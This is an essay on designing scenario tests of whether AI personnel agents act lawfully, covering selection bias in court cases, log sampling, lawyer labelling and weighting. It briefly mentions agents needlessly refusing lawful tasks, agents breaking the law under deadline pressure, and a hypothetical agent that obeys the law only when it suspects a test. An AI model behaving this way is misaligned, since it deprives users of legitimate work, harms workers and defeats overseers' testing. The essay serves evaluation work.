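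Litigation is expensive, so court cases also tend to involve disputes that mattered to somebody, and a test drawn from judicial opinions is unlikely to consist mostly of trivial breaches. The test will leave out some serious harm, such as small underpayments to hundreds of workers, but an agent that fails it has probably failed at something worth fixing.

The strongest argument for testing with judicial opinions may be that they contain an authoritative answer. Lawfare's account of the Cambridge workshop gives this as a reason to align AI with law instead of morality, since law comes from a small set of recognised sources and has established ways to resolve disagreements about its meaning.

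Questions that a higher court has settled provide the most reliable labels, but they may no longer be hard. The test builder can keep some of the difficulty by changing the facts, but then has to decide whether the ruling still applies.

### Do capable agents pass the clear cases?

A tester comparing agents learns little from clear cases that every capable agent passes. Some clear cases seem to be that easy. For example, GPT-5.4 almost never chose unlawful interview questions under the insurer's memo.

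But agents often broke the law when users asked for nothing illegal, both in Lichkovski and colleagues' European test and in Hui and colleagues' copyright test. A lawyer who read the copyright notices would have easily chosen the right images, but in many of the violations the agent had never opened the file that contained the notices.

A case can therefore be easy for a lawyer and hard for an agent. Suppose the packer's supervisor had approved her leave in writing, but the approval was in a folder the agent had no particular reason to open. Sending the letter would be plainly unlawful. An agent with a five o'clock deadline might send it anyway, and a test made only of legally difficult cases would not reveal the problem.

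Clear cases can also help compare agents. About 210 clearly lawful scenarios per agent would be enough to detect that A refuses lawful tasks more often than B. That is not many more than the 140 boundary scenarios, and the result would favour B instead of A.

### The danger of generalising from litigated cases

Legal theorists have had a similar argument about judges. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a judge who decides one dispute often makes a rule for later ones too. Many lawyers consider this an advantage, because a real dispute shows the judge what a rule would do in practice.

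Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) argues that the dispute before a judge may mislead her when she makes a rule. A rule covers a large class of future events, so she needs to know what those events will be like. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. For instance, someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane is likely to exaggerate the chance of another. The judge has one vivid example in front of her, and having to decide it may make it even harder to think about the other events the rule will cover.

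Schauer's examples include *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 case in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders. The US Supreme Court wanted to protect the civil rights movement from ruinous lawsuits, so it adopted a rule that makes it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit. Schauer thinks the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had considered libel suits by public officials in general. He offers his examples as proof that this distortion can happen, but does not claim that they are typical or that the rule is wrong.

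His most useful point for a tester is that judges may think a rule needs changing if the only cases that reach court are the 1% it gets wrong, even though a rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is probably a good one. A developer could make the same mistake with an agent. If the personnel agent handles 99% of absences correctly, but the developer sees only its failures on a test drawn from judicial opinions, she may rewrite its instructions to correct them and cause new errors in ordinary cases.

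The selection effect makes this mistake more likely. Schauer's argument requires only that moderately clear cases are less likely to reach trial and appeal than evenly balanced ones.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, add that courts do not see people who comply with a rule or give up an activity because of it. A judge who hears disputes about attendance policies does not see the employer that follows the law, or the one that dropped its policy for fear of a lawsuit. They quote the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought litigated cases resemble ordinary disputes about as much as "homicidal mania" resembles normal life.

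People outside the courts can also generalise badly from cases. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that restaurants across the United States began serving cooler coffee after a jury ordered McDonald's to compensate a customer for a hot coffee spill. Their owners would have heard about the verdict, but probably not about similar suits that courts dismissed, or the billions of hot drinks that injured nobody. A developer who chose scenarios from well-known verdicts might likewise end up with an agent that is too cautious.

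### In defence of deciding case by case

Emily Sherwin replied to Schauer in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). She finds his warnings about bias persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe, partly because courts can learn over time.

Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) builds on her point. Appeals judges see less of the emotional detail that might sway a trial judge, and they can correct the trial judge's mistakes. Courts in different places can also try different answers to the same question, which lets lawyers and later judges compare the results and abandon the bad answers. Rachlinski thinks the US Supreme Court is more exposed to the biases Schauer describes, because no higher court reviews its decisions and no equivalent court offers a competing answer.

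Rachlinski acknowledges that single cases can distort judgement. He describes an experiment about a pilot who survived a plane crash but died of cold while walking to safety. People awarded more compensation if he had almost reached a town than if he had hardly started, although the loss was the same. Legislatures avoid some of these errors because they consider many cases together and regularly weigh one public goal against another. But they lack many of the courts' ways of correcting mistakes, and Rachlinski concludes that neither way of making law is better in general.

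Schauer anticipates the objection that courts correct their own bad rules. He answers that if a bad rule makes results predictable, people will settle, and judges will see few cases in which they could change it. He suggests that courts decide early cases narrowly and wait for more examples before making a broad rule.

Vivid cases can sway lawmakers too. Schauer and Zeckhauser point to Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities and is named after a murdered child. A test builder who starts from statutes instead of court opinions may also think first of the violations that made the news.

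The defence of the common law relies on many courts considering a question over time, so it offers little support for drawing a general lesson from one opinion. To test whether an agent understands the notice rule, a test builder should use several rulings from different courts and check whether later judges followed them.

Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that close attention to the facts helps a judge decide the dispute in front of her, but they object to generalising from that dispute. The packer's case can therefore provide a good label for her dismissal, even though it is poor evidence of how often employers break the law. The label remains useful even if the case led the judge to make an unwise rule, because the rule is still law and the agent has to follow it.

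### How to tell which cases are close

A test builder who wants boundary cases cannot assume that a collection of judicial opinions will supply them. Medical malpractice trials, for example, seem to involve a disproportionate number of weak claims. Organisations that are often in court may also contest a case they should clearly lose under current law, hoping to change it.

Schauer and Zeckhauser give an example in which both sides choose extreme cases. A tobacco company settles two dozen claims and accepts the verdict in a dozen more. It appeals only the case in which the warnings were especially obvious and the smoker kept smoking after becoming ill. A lawyer for smokers also settles most claims but appeals for a sympathetic client who was hardly careless. A test built from those two appeals would contain the strongest case for each side and none of the cases in between.

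The test builder therefore needs to judge each case separately. The builder can, for example, give independent lawyers the evidence and the law as they stood before the ruling and ask them to predict the result. The lawyers should not know what the court decided, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. The lawyers also need more than the short summaries that the law students in the UK tribunal study had.

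A small panel can easily misjudge how close a case is. Suppose a tester asks five lawyers and calls a case close if they split three to two. If their opinions are independent, this method will flag about 63% of the cases that divide the whole profession evenly, but also about 8% of the cases on which nine in ten lawyers agree. In a collection with 100 evenly divided cases and 900 of the clearer ones, more than half of the cases the panel called close would be clearer ones. If the tester instead asked 15 lawyers and required at least five dissenters, the figures would improve to about 88% and 1%.

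The tester should ask each lawyer for a probability as well as a prediction. If every lawyer thinks the packer has a 55% chance of winning, they will all predict that she wins, and a close case will look clear.

It may also help to show the lawyers several cases at once. Rachlinski describes an experiment in which people who saw only one case imposed higher damages for a fraud than for a dangerous product, while people who saw both imposed higher damages for the dangerous product. Lawyers might similarly overstate how close a case is if they have nothing to compare it with.

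### Matching the cases to the purpose

The same scenario can appear in tests with different purposes, but the rest of the test and the conclusion will differ.

| Purpose | Suitable case mix | Claim that a good score would support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often the agent will break the law | Clearly lawful, boundary and clearly unlawful situations in the same shares as in the deployment population, or in known shares that the tester can reweight | In this use, the agent will break the law in about this share of tasks. |
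| Find the agent's weaknesses | Situations likely to make it fail, including boundary cases, clear cases with pressure or facts that are easy to miss, and violations that nobody would notice | The tester looked for these kinds of failure and found few or none. |
| Check its grasp of a legal distinction | Matched scenarios on both sides of the decision standard, some clear and some close, with labels that rest on settled law where possible | The agent responds correctly to the fact that makes the legal difference. |

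## How can a scenario set be built to represent an agent's work?

A tester who wants to estimate how often an agent will break the law should start from the agent's work and use court opinions only for the situations they cover well. The tester first defines the population of tasks the agent will handle in deployment, samples from it, and has lawyers sort the sampled tasks by clarity and field of law. The tester then finds the groups that the test lacks, fills them from other sources, weights the results, and reports each group separately. No published legality test for agents appears to follow all of these steps, so most of the evidence about the steps comes from other kinds of AI evaluation.

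### Define the deployment population

The warehouse company might define its population as every task its personnel agent will handle for its US warehouses over the next year, with the agent's current instructions, files and permissions. If the company later gives the agent access to medical records or uses it in Canada, the population changes and the old score may no longer apply. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, similarly argue that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools and safeguards, not just the model.

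The tester also has to decide what counts as one task. If a manager asks for 40 termination letters and the agent wrongly sends one, it has failed either its only task or one task in 40. Counting letters is usually better, because each one involves a separate legal decision. Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who study courts should look at individual orders instead of whole cases.

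### Sample the agent's tasks

If the agent or an earlier version of it is already at work, its logs are the best source of tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on ChatGPT. Researchers draw conversations at random from an existing model's traffic, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies with a given fault is the forecast of how common that fault will be after release.

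The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, the researchers compared the method with predictions based on prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The method was right 92% of the time, and the predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many of those rates had hardly changed, so random sampling may be most valuable when a new agent behaves differently from the old one.

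Real tasks are also harder for an agent to recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. An AI henchman that obeyed the law only when it suspected a test would therefore have fewer clues that it was being tested.

An agent needs files and tools as well as a request. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only network services, another model could no longer reliably distinguish its imitations from real runs. The warehouse company could more simply give the agent a copy of the leave records as they stood on the day of the request, and a mail program that stores letters without sending them.

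Logs also have selection effects. OpenAI's researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let the company use their data. A similar sample would omit nearly all of a personnel agent's work. People also stop asking an agent for things it refuses to do, and a manager with a delicate problem may call a colleague instead of using the agent.

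Personnel logs contain private information, such as the packer's account of her mother's illness. Before an outside tester sees the logs, someone at the company who already has access to them should remove names and other identifying details but keep the facts that matter legally. Replacing each date with a random one could change whether the packer gave notice in time, but moving every date in her file by the same number of days would preserve the intervals between them.

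A new agent has no logs, so the tester has to start from descriptions of the job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) counts 5,806 tasks that involve a computer in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Such a list can remind a tester of work she would have overlooked, but it does not show how often one company's staff do each task. To find out, the company could ask its personnel staff to record every request they receive for a month, though a month in spring would miss the rush of seasonal hiring.

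An outside auditor who cannot see a company's logs may have to use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. If a fault occurred in 10 of 10,000 replies, a forecast wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24. The researchers did not test whether public data works as well for agents.

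A random sample contains few rare situations. If 1% of the personnel agent's tasks are clearly unlawful, a sample of 500 will include about five. The tester can instead sample more heavily where such tasks are likely, as long as she records the rates she uses. For example, she might take one in 10 of the tasks that mention illness or dismissal and one in 1,000 of the others. Each sampled task from the first group then represents 10 tasks, and each from the second represents 1,000.

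### Have lawyers sort the tasks

Lawyers then assign each sampled task to a field of law, such as leave or pay, and decide whether it is clearly lawful, a boundary case or clearly unlawful. They should finish before anyone runs the agent, so that its mistakes do not influence which tasks they consider doubtful.

Even a low rate of sorting errors can badly distort the small groups. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 tasks are clearly lawful and 40 are boundary cases. If a lawyer wrongly calls 2% of the clearly lawful tasks doubtful, she adds 19 easy tasks to the boundary group, and they make up almost a third of it. A second lawyer should therefore reread every task that the first did not consider clearly lawful, along with a random selection of the rest.

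The shares from this sorting are estimates. If 10 of the 1,000 tasks are clearly unlawful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. A forecast of how many violations the agent will commit is at least that uncertain, however many unlawful scenarios the test contains.

A language model might help with sorting by field. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 match test tasks to kinds of work, and it agreed with two human annotators about 90% of the time. Deciding how clear the law is requires more judgement, and their result does not show that a model can do it.

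### Find the empty groups

The tester can now compare the sample with the scenarios she already has. For the warehouse company and a set of 200 scenarios from court opinions, the comparison might look like this (the numbers are fictional):

| Field | Share of the agent's tasks | Scenarios from opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours | 38% | 40 |
| Workers' records and privacy | 30% | 0 |
| Leave and absence | 26% | 90 |
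| Hiring | 4.5% | 15 |
| Dismissal and discipline | 1.5% | 55 |

This test has no scenario like a supervisor's request to see a colleague's medical certificate, although requests about records make up almost a third of the work. The tester should make the same comparison for each level of clarity within a field, because the 40 scenarios about pay might all be boundary cases.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 43 tests of AI agents. They estimate that 70% of legal work and 88% of management work is digital, but those fields supplied only 0.3% and 1.4% of the test tasks. The researchers suspect that test builders prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check. Legality testers show a similar preference when they leave out disputed questions to keep their labels reliable.

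### Fill them from other sources

The company's logs should supply most of the clearly lawful scenarios, since they contain so many. For the other groups, the tester may have to look elsewhere, and every alternative source has a selection effect.

| Source | What it can add | Its own selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dockets | Lawsuits that settled or ended without an opinion | Only disputes that someone took to court, often with few facts |
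| Complaints | Detailed accounts of alleged violations, including clear ones that later settled | Only the plaintiff's version, from people able and willing to sue |
| Insurers' closed-claim files | Evidence about claims that ended without a lawsuit | Only insured risks, claims that someone made, and files that an insurer agrees to share |
| Clear variants of decided cases | Plainly lawful and plainly unlawful versions of a situation | The people and subjects still come from litigation, and a writer chooses which fact to change |
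| Public incident reports | Failures peculiar to AI agents | Only what someone noticed and disclosed |

The simplest way to use dockets is to pick case numbers at random and read what the parties filed. Kastellec and Lax (2008) give similar advice in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, where they say that researchers studying the US Supreme Court can often learn enough from a random sample of the cases it declined to hear. Many of the suits sampled from dockets will have no ruling on whether the defendant acted lawfully, so lawyers would have to supply the labels.

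Complaints are easier to turn into scenarios because they are written as stories. The tester can treat the allegations as true, but the resulting scenario will often be too clear. For example, the packer's complaint would state that she told her supervisor about her mother's illness, but it might not mention that her message never asked for leave.

A closed-claim file is the record an insurer keeps after it has paid or rejected a claim. It may contain evidence from both sides, which makes it the best of these sources for disputes that settled early. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, report that researchers rarely have data on settled cases except in a few fields, such as medical malpractice, where insurers' records provide it. The warehouse company might get these files more easily if it has insurance against employees' claims, because it could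 ask its own insurer. The tester would still need a lawyer to read the evidence and label the conduct.

A tester can make a clear variant of a decided case by moving one fact away from the decision standard, as in the versions of the packer's case in which her supervisor approved the leave in writing or she had no reason for her absences. The label then depends much less on one judge's opinion. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists facts to consider for criminal cases. Changing what someone did, what they intended, how much harm resulted or whether they acted in self-defence can alter the legal result, but changing the defendant's wealth or rewording the story should not. Testers can use changes of the second kind to check that an agent ignores legally irrelevant details.

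In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made 11,478 pairs from Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, one version of the case supports the charge and the other differs in a single decisive condition. They removed wording that revealed the outcome, chose which condition to change, generated the new version, ran automated checks on the facts and the law, and had criminal-law annotators inspect a sample. The models they studied sometimes kept the guilty verdict even when the change had removed its legal basis.

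In a separate set of cases, the same researchers also shortened some accounts by removing only inessential details, so that the charge still stood. They did this so that a model could not use an account's shorter length to guess that the evidence was insufficient. Someone making variants of the packer's case should likewise avoid giving an extra document only to the unlawful versions.

Variants tend to be simpler than real situations. The cases that Chen and colleagues constructed average about 135 Chinese characters, while the court cases in one of their other collections average 889. An agent can find a supervisor's approval more easily in a short summary than in a year of messages.

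Several variants of one case also provide less information than the same number of separate cases. Suppose a test has four variants of each of 50 opinions, and an agent's results on variants of the same opinion have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 scenarios are then about as informative as 80 unrelated ones.

Test builders can compare their scenarios with the failures in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about AI agents' failures, and write scenarios for the kinds they have missed. The registry does not contain risk rates that testers could use to weight the scenarios, because public reports do not record how many times agents did the same thing without incident.

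Testers still have to invent the kinds of violations that nobody discovers. For example, they could give the personnel agent a payroll target that it could meet by rounding every shift down by five minutes.

### Weight the results

The finished test may still have the wrong proportions. Weighting corrects them by counting some scenarios more than others. A scenario's weight is its group's share of the agent's work divided by the group's share of the test. If the company uses 200 scenarios with the case mix from the earlier two-agent example, the weights are:

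| Group | Scenarios | Share of the test | Share of the work | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 30 | 15% | 95% | 6.33 |
| Boundary | 140 | 70% | 4% | 0.057 |
| Clearly unlawful | 30 | 15% | 1% | 0.067 |

The overall error rate is the total weight of the scenarios on which the agent erred, divided by the total weight of all scenarios. One needless refusal in a clearly lawful scenario raises this rate by 3.2 percentage points, while one error in a boundary case raises it by 0.03 points.

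The result is correct on average but imprecise, because 30 scenarios carry almost the whole estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, where w is the weight of each scenario:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

Here the weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 1,204, so the effective sample size is 200² ÷ 1,204, or about 33. The weighted average is roughly as precise as an average from 33 tasks drawn at random from the agent's work. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores that the agent's results may vary more in some groups than in others.

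An agent that made no errors on the 30 clearly lawful scenarios could still have a true error rate near 10% on such tasks. If it wrongly refused one in ten, it would have a 4% chance of passing all 30. At the company, it would wrongly refuse about 950 of every 10,000 tasks it received.

There is no agreed minimum for the effective sample size. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which deals with panels of simulated consumers, treats more than 10% of the actual sample as adequate. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a study of how to compare language models, uses 50% as a warning line. The effective sample size in the company's test is 17% of the actual sample, so it meets only the first standard. A tester should instead ask whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the decision the company has to make.

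Another common remedy is to cap the largest weights, but this can seriously bias the estimate. If the tester lowered the weight of clearly lawful scenarios from 6.33 to 2, the effective sample size would rise only from 33 to about 41. But the expected estimate for agent B in the earlier example would rise from 2.4% to 4.9%, because boundary cases would count too much.

Adding scenarios to the heavily weighted group works better, but a 200-scenario test with exactly the same proportions as the work would include only eight boundary cases and two clearly unlawful ones. The company would have a good estimate of its overall error rate and almost no information about violations. A test with 300 clearly lawful scenarios and 150 in each of the other groups would be a reasonable compromise. Its effective sample size is about 331, and an agent that makes no errors on the 150 unlawful scenarios probably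 fails on fewer than 2% of such tasks.

The tester should report each group's errors separately, along with the number of scenarios, so that a company with a different case mix can calculate its own average. Qi and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents by checking whether one is at least as good as the other on every measure. If neither is, the choice depends on how the company will use the agent. They also distinguish weighting situations by how common they are from weighting them by how much harm they could cause. Weighting by frequency gives an error rate, and weighting by harm gives a measure of risk. A tester who combines both kinds of weight in one number should also publish the plain error rate.

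### When a kind of situation is missing

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of situation that is absent from the test. There is no result to weight, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by the situation's share of the test, which is zero. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reuses old benchmarks to predict language models' scores on new ones, states the general condition that the old set must cover everything that occurs in the new one.

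The tester can still calculate how much the missing part might affect the agent's overall error rate. Suppose she never found scenarios about workers' records, which are 30% of the work, and the agent's weighted error rate on the other 70% is 5%. The overall rate would be 3.5% (0.7 × 5%) if the agent made no errors on records, and 33.5% (3.5% + 30%) if it got every records task wrong. The true rate must lie between these bounds as long as the 5% is right.

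The 5% is an estimate. If it came from 10 errors in 200 equally weighted scenarios, the true error rate for the tested part could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%. The bounds would then widen to about 1.7% and 36.3%.

A tester who reported 5% for all of the agent's work, instead of these wide bounds, would be assuming that the agent handles records as well as it handles everything else. She could narrow the bounds with a weaker assumption. If she had good reason to think that the agent errs on no more than 20% of tasks involving records, the upper bound would fall to 9.5%. If only 2% of the work were missing from the scenario set, the range would be 4.9% to 6.9% without any assumption, so it makes sense to fill the largest gaps first unless errors in a smaller one could cause much more harm.

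Checking a sample of the agent's real work can reveal unsuspected gaps in the scenario set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for correcting automated grading of AI systems, has experts label a small sample in each new setting instead of assuming that the correction still holds. The company's lawyers could likewise label 400 randomly chosen tasks from the agent's first month. If the test predicted an error rate of 2.4%, they should find about 10 errors. If they found 25, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the tester should look for a missing group, outdated shares or scenarios that were easier than the real tasks.

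### Can a formula correct for selection?

Economists have a well-known method for estimating relationships from a selected sample, which James Heckman published in 1979. It uses two equations. One describes the outcome, such as the damages a court awards:

y = βx + u

Here x stands for facts the researcher can see, such as the worker's wage, β for their effect, and u for everything else. The other equation describes which cases reach court. A case appears in the data only if:

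γz + v > 0

In this equation, z stands for the visible facts that influence selection, γ for their effect, and v for the hidden influences. If u and v are related, the decided cases give a misleading picture. For example, an angry email that the researcher never sees might raise both the award and the chance of a trial. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution and v has a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among the cases that appear is:

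βx + ρσλ(γz), where λ(c) = φ(c) ÷ Φ(c)

The first term is what the researcher wants to know, and the second is the distortion caused by selection. ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. λ is large for cases that reached court despite a low chance of doing so, because they probably had something unusual about them that the researcher cannot see. It is about 2.06 for a case that had a 5% chance of reaching court and 0.11 for one that had a 95% chance.

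The researcher first estimates each case's chance of appearing, then calculates λ and includes it when estimating the effect of x on y. The first step needs data on cases that did not appear, such as settled disputes, which a collection of opinions lacks by definition.

The method also needs a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, the researcher must use the same facts to explain both, and can separate selection from outcome only by assuming that the unobserved influences follow a normal distribution. Most of the facts in an opinion don't meet this requirement, because facts such as the strength of the evidence, the size of the loss and the quality of the lawyers affect whether a dispute settles but probably also affect who wins.

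The judge's writing habits are one possible candidate. Some judges write more opinions than others, and where a court assigns cases at random, the packer's chance of getting such a judge would not depend on her message. But judges who write more might also rule differently. Even if they did not, the tester would need the docket to find the cases without opinions, and the correction would apply only to the last stage of selection, so it would not account for disputes that settled before anyone sued.

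Hylton and Kim propose a way to correct for selection bias using only court opinions. They assume that a case reaches an appeals court only if the damages exceed a hidden threshold, which depends on the cost of litigation and the parties' disagreement about who will win. They estimate the cost from the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion. They applied this method to 136 Louisiana wrongful-death appeals from 1901 to 1950. In a conventional analysis, courts awarded about $4,000 more for the death of a white person than of a Black person in otherwise similar cases. The correction raised the estimated gap to about $6,150.

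Hylton and Kim present this correction mainly as a proof of concept. It depends on their theory that people litigate because both sides are too optimistic, and on the assumption that the hidden influences are normally distributed. A more valuable claim may also attract more lawyers, so the number of lawyers might reflect the claim's value as well as cost. The method estimates amounts of money, and Hylton and Kim leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether conduct was lawful, to future research.

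How much a correction matters depends on how the cases were selected. Kastellec and Lax simulated a Supreme Court and specified its views on police searches, then tried to predict how it would decide cases it did not hear. Their predictions were wrong about 19% of the time when they learned from randomly selected cases, and 18% of the time when they learned from close cases. When the Court instead picked anomalous decisions against the police, the predictions were wrong 53% of the time, much worse than guessing that the Court would approve every search.

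The close cases nevertheless overstated the share of decisions against the police by 11 percentage points. Similarly, close cases may help a tester learn how a fact changes the legal result, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often conduct is unlawful.

Kastellec and Lax suggest modelling the selection of cases directly, perhaps with Heckman's method, but note that many scholars have doubts about that method. In a legality test, such a model could improve an estimate of how courts treat certain facts, but it could not show how an agent behaves in a situation missing from the scenario set. Testers can learn that only by putting the agent in the situation, so a tester with a limited budget should usually spend it on new scenarios.

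### A checklist for auditors

An auditor reading someone else's legality test can ask:

1. Which agent, instructions, users, places and period does the result apply to?
2. Did the shares of each kind of task come from logs, a survey or a guess, and how old are they?
3. Which tasks did the logs or legal sources leave out?
4. Who decided which scenarios were clear, and had they already seen the rulings or the agent's answers?
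5. How many separate cases are in each group, counting all the variants of one case together?
6. What is the effective sample size, and how many scenarios carry most of the estimate?
7. What share of the work has no counterpart in the test, and how wide are the bounds if the agent fails on all of it?
8. Does the report list over-refusals and violations separately for each group?
9. Has anyone compared the predicted error rate with a random sample of the agent's real work?
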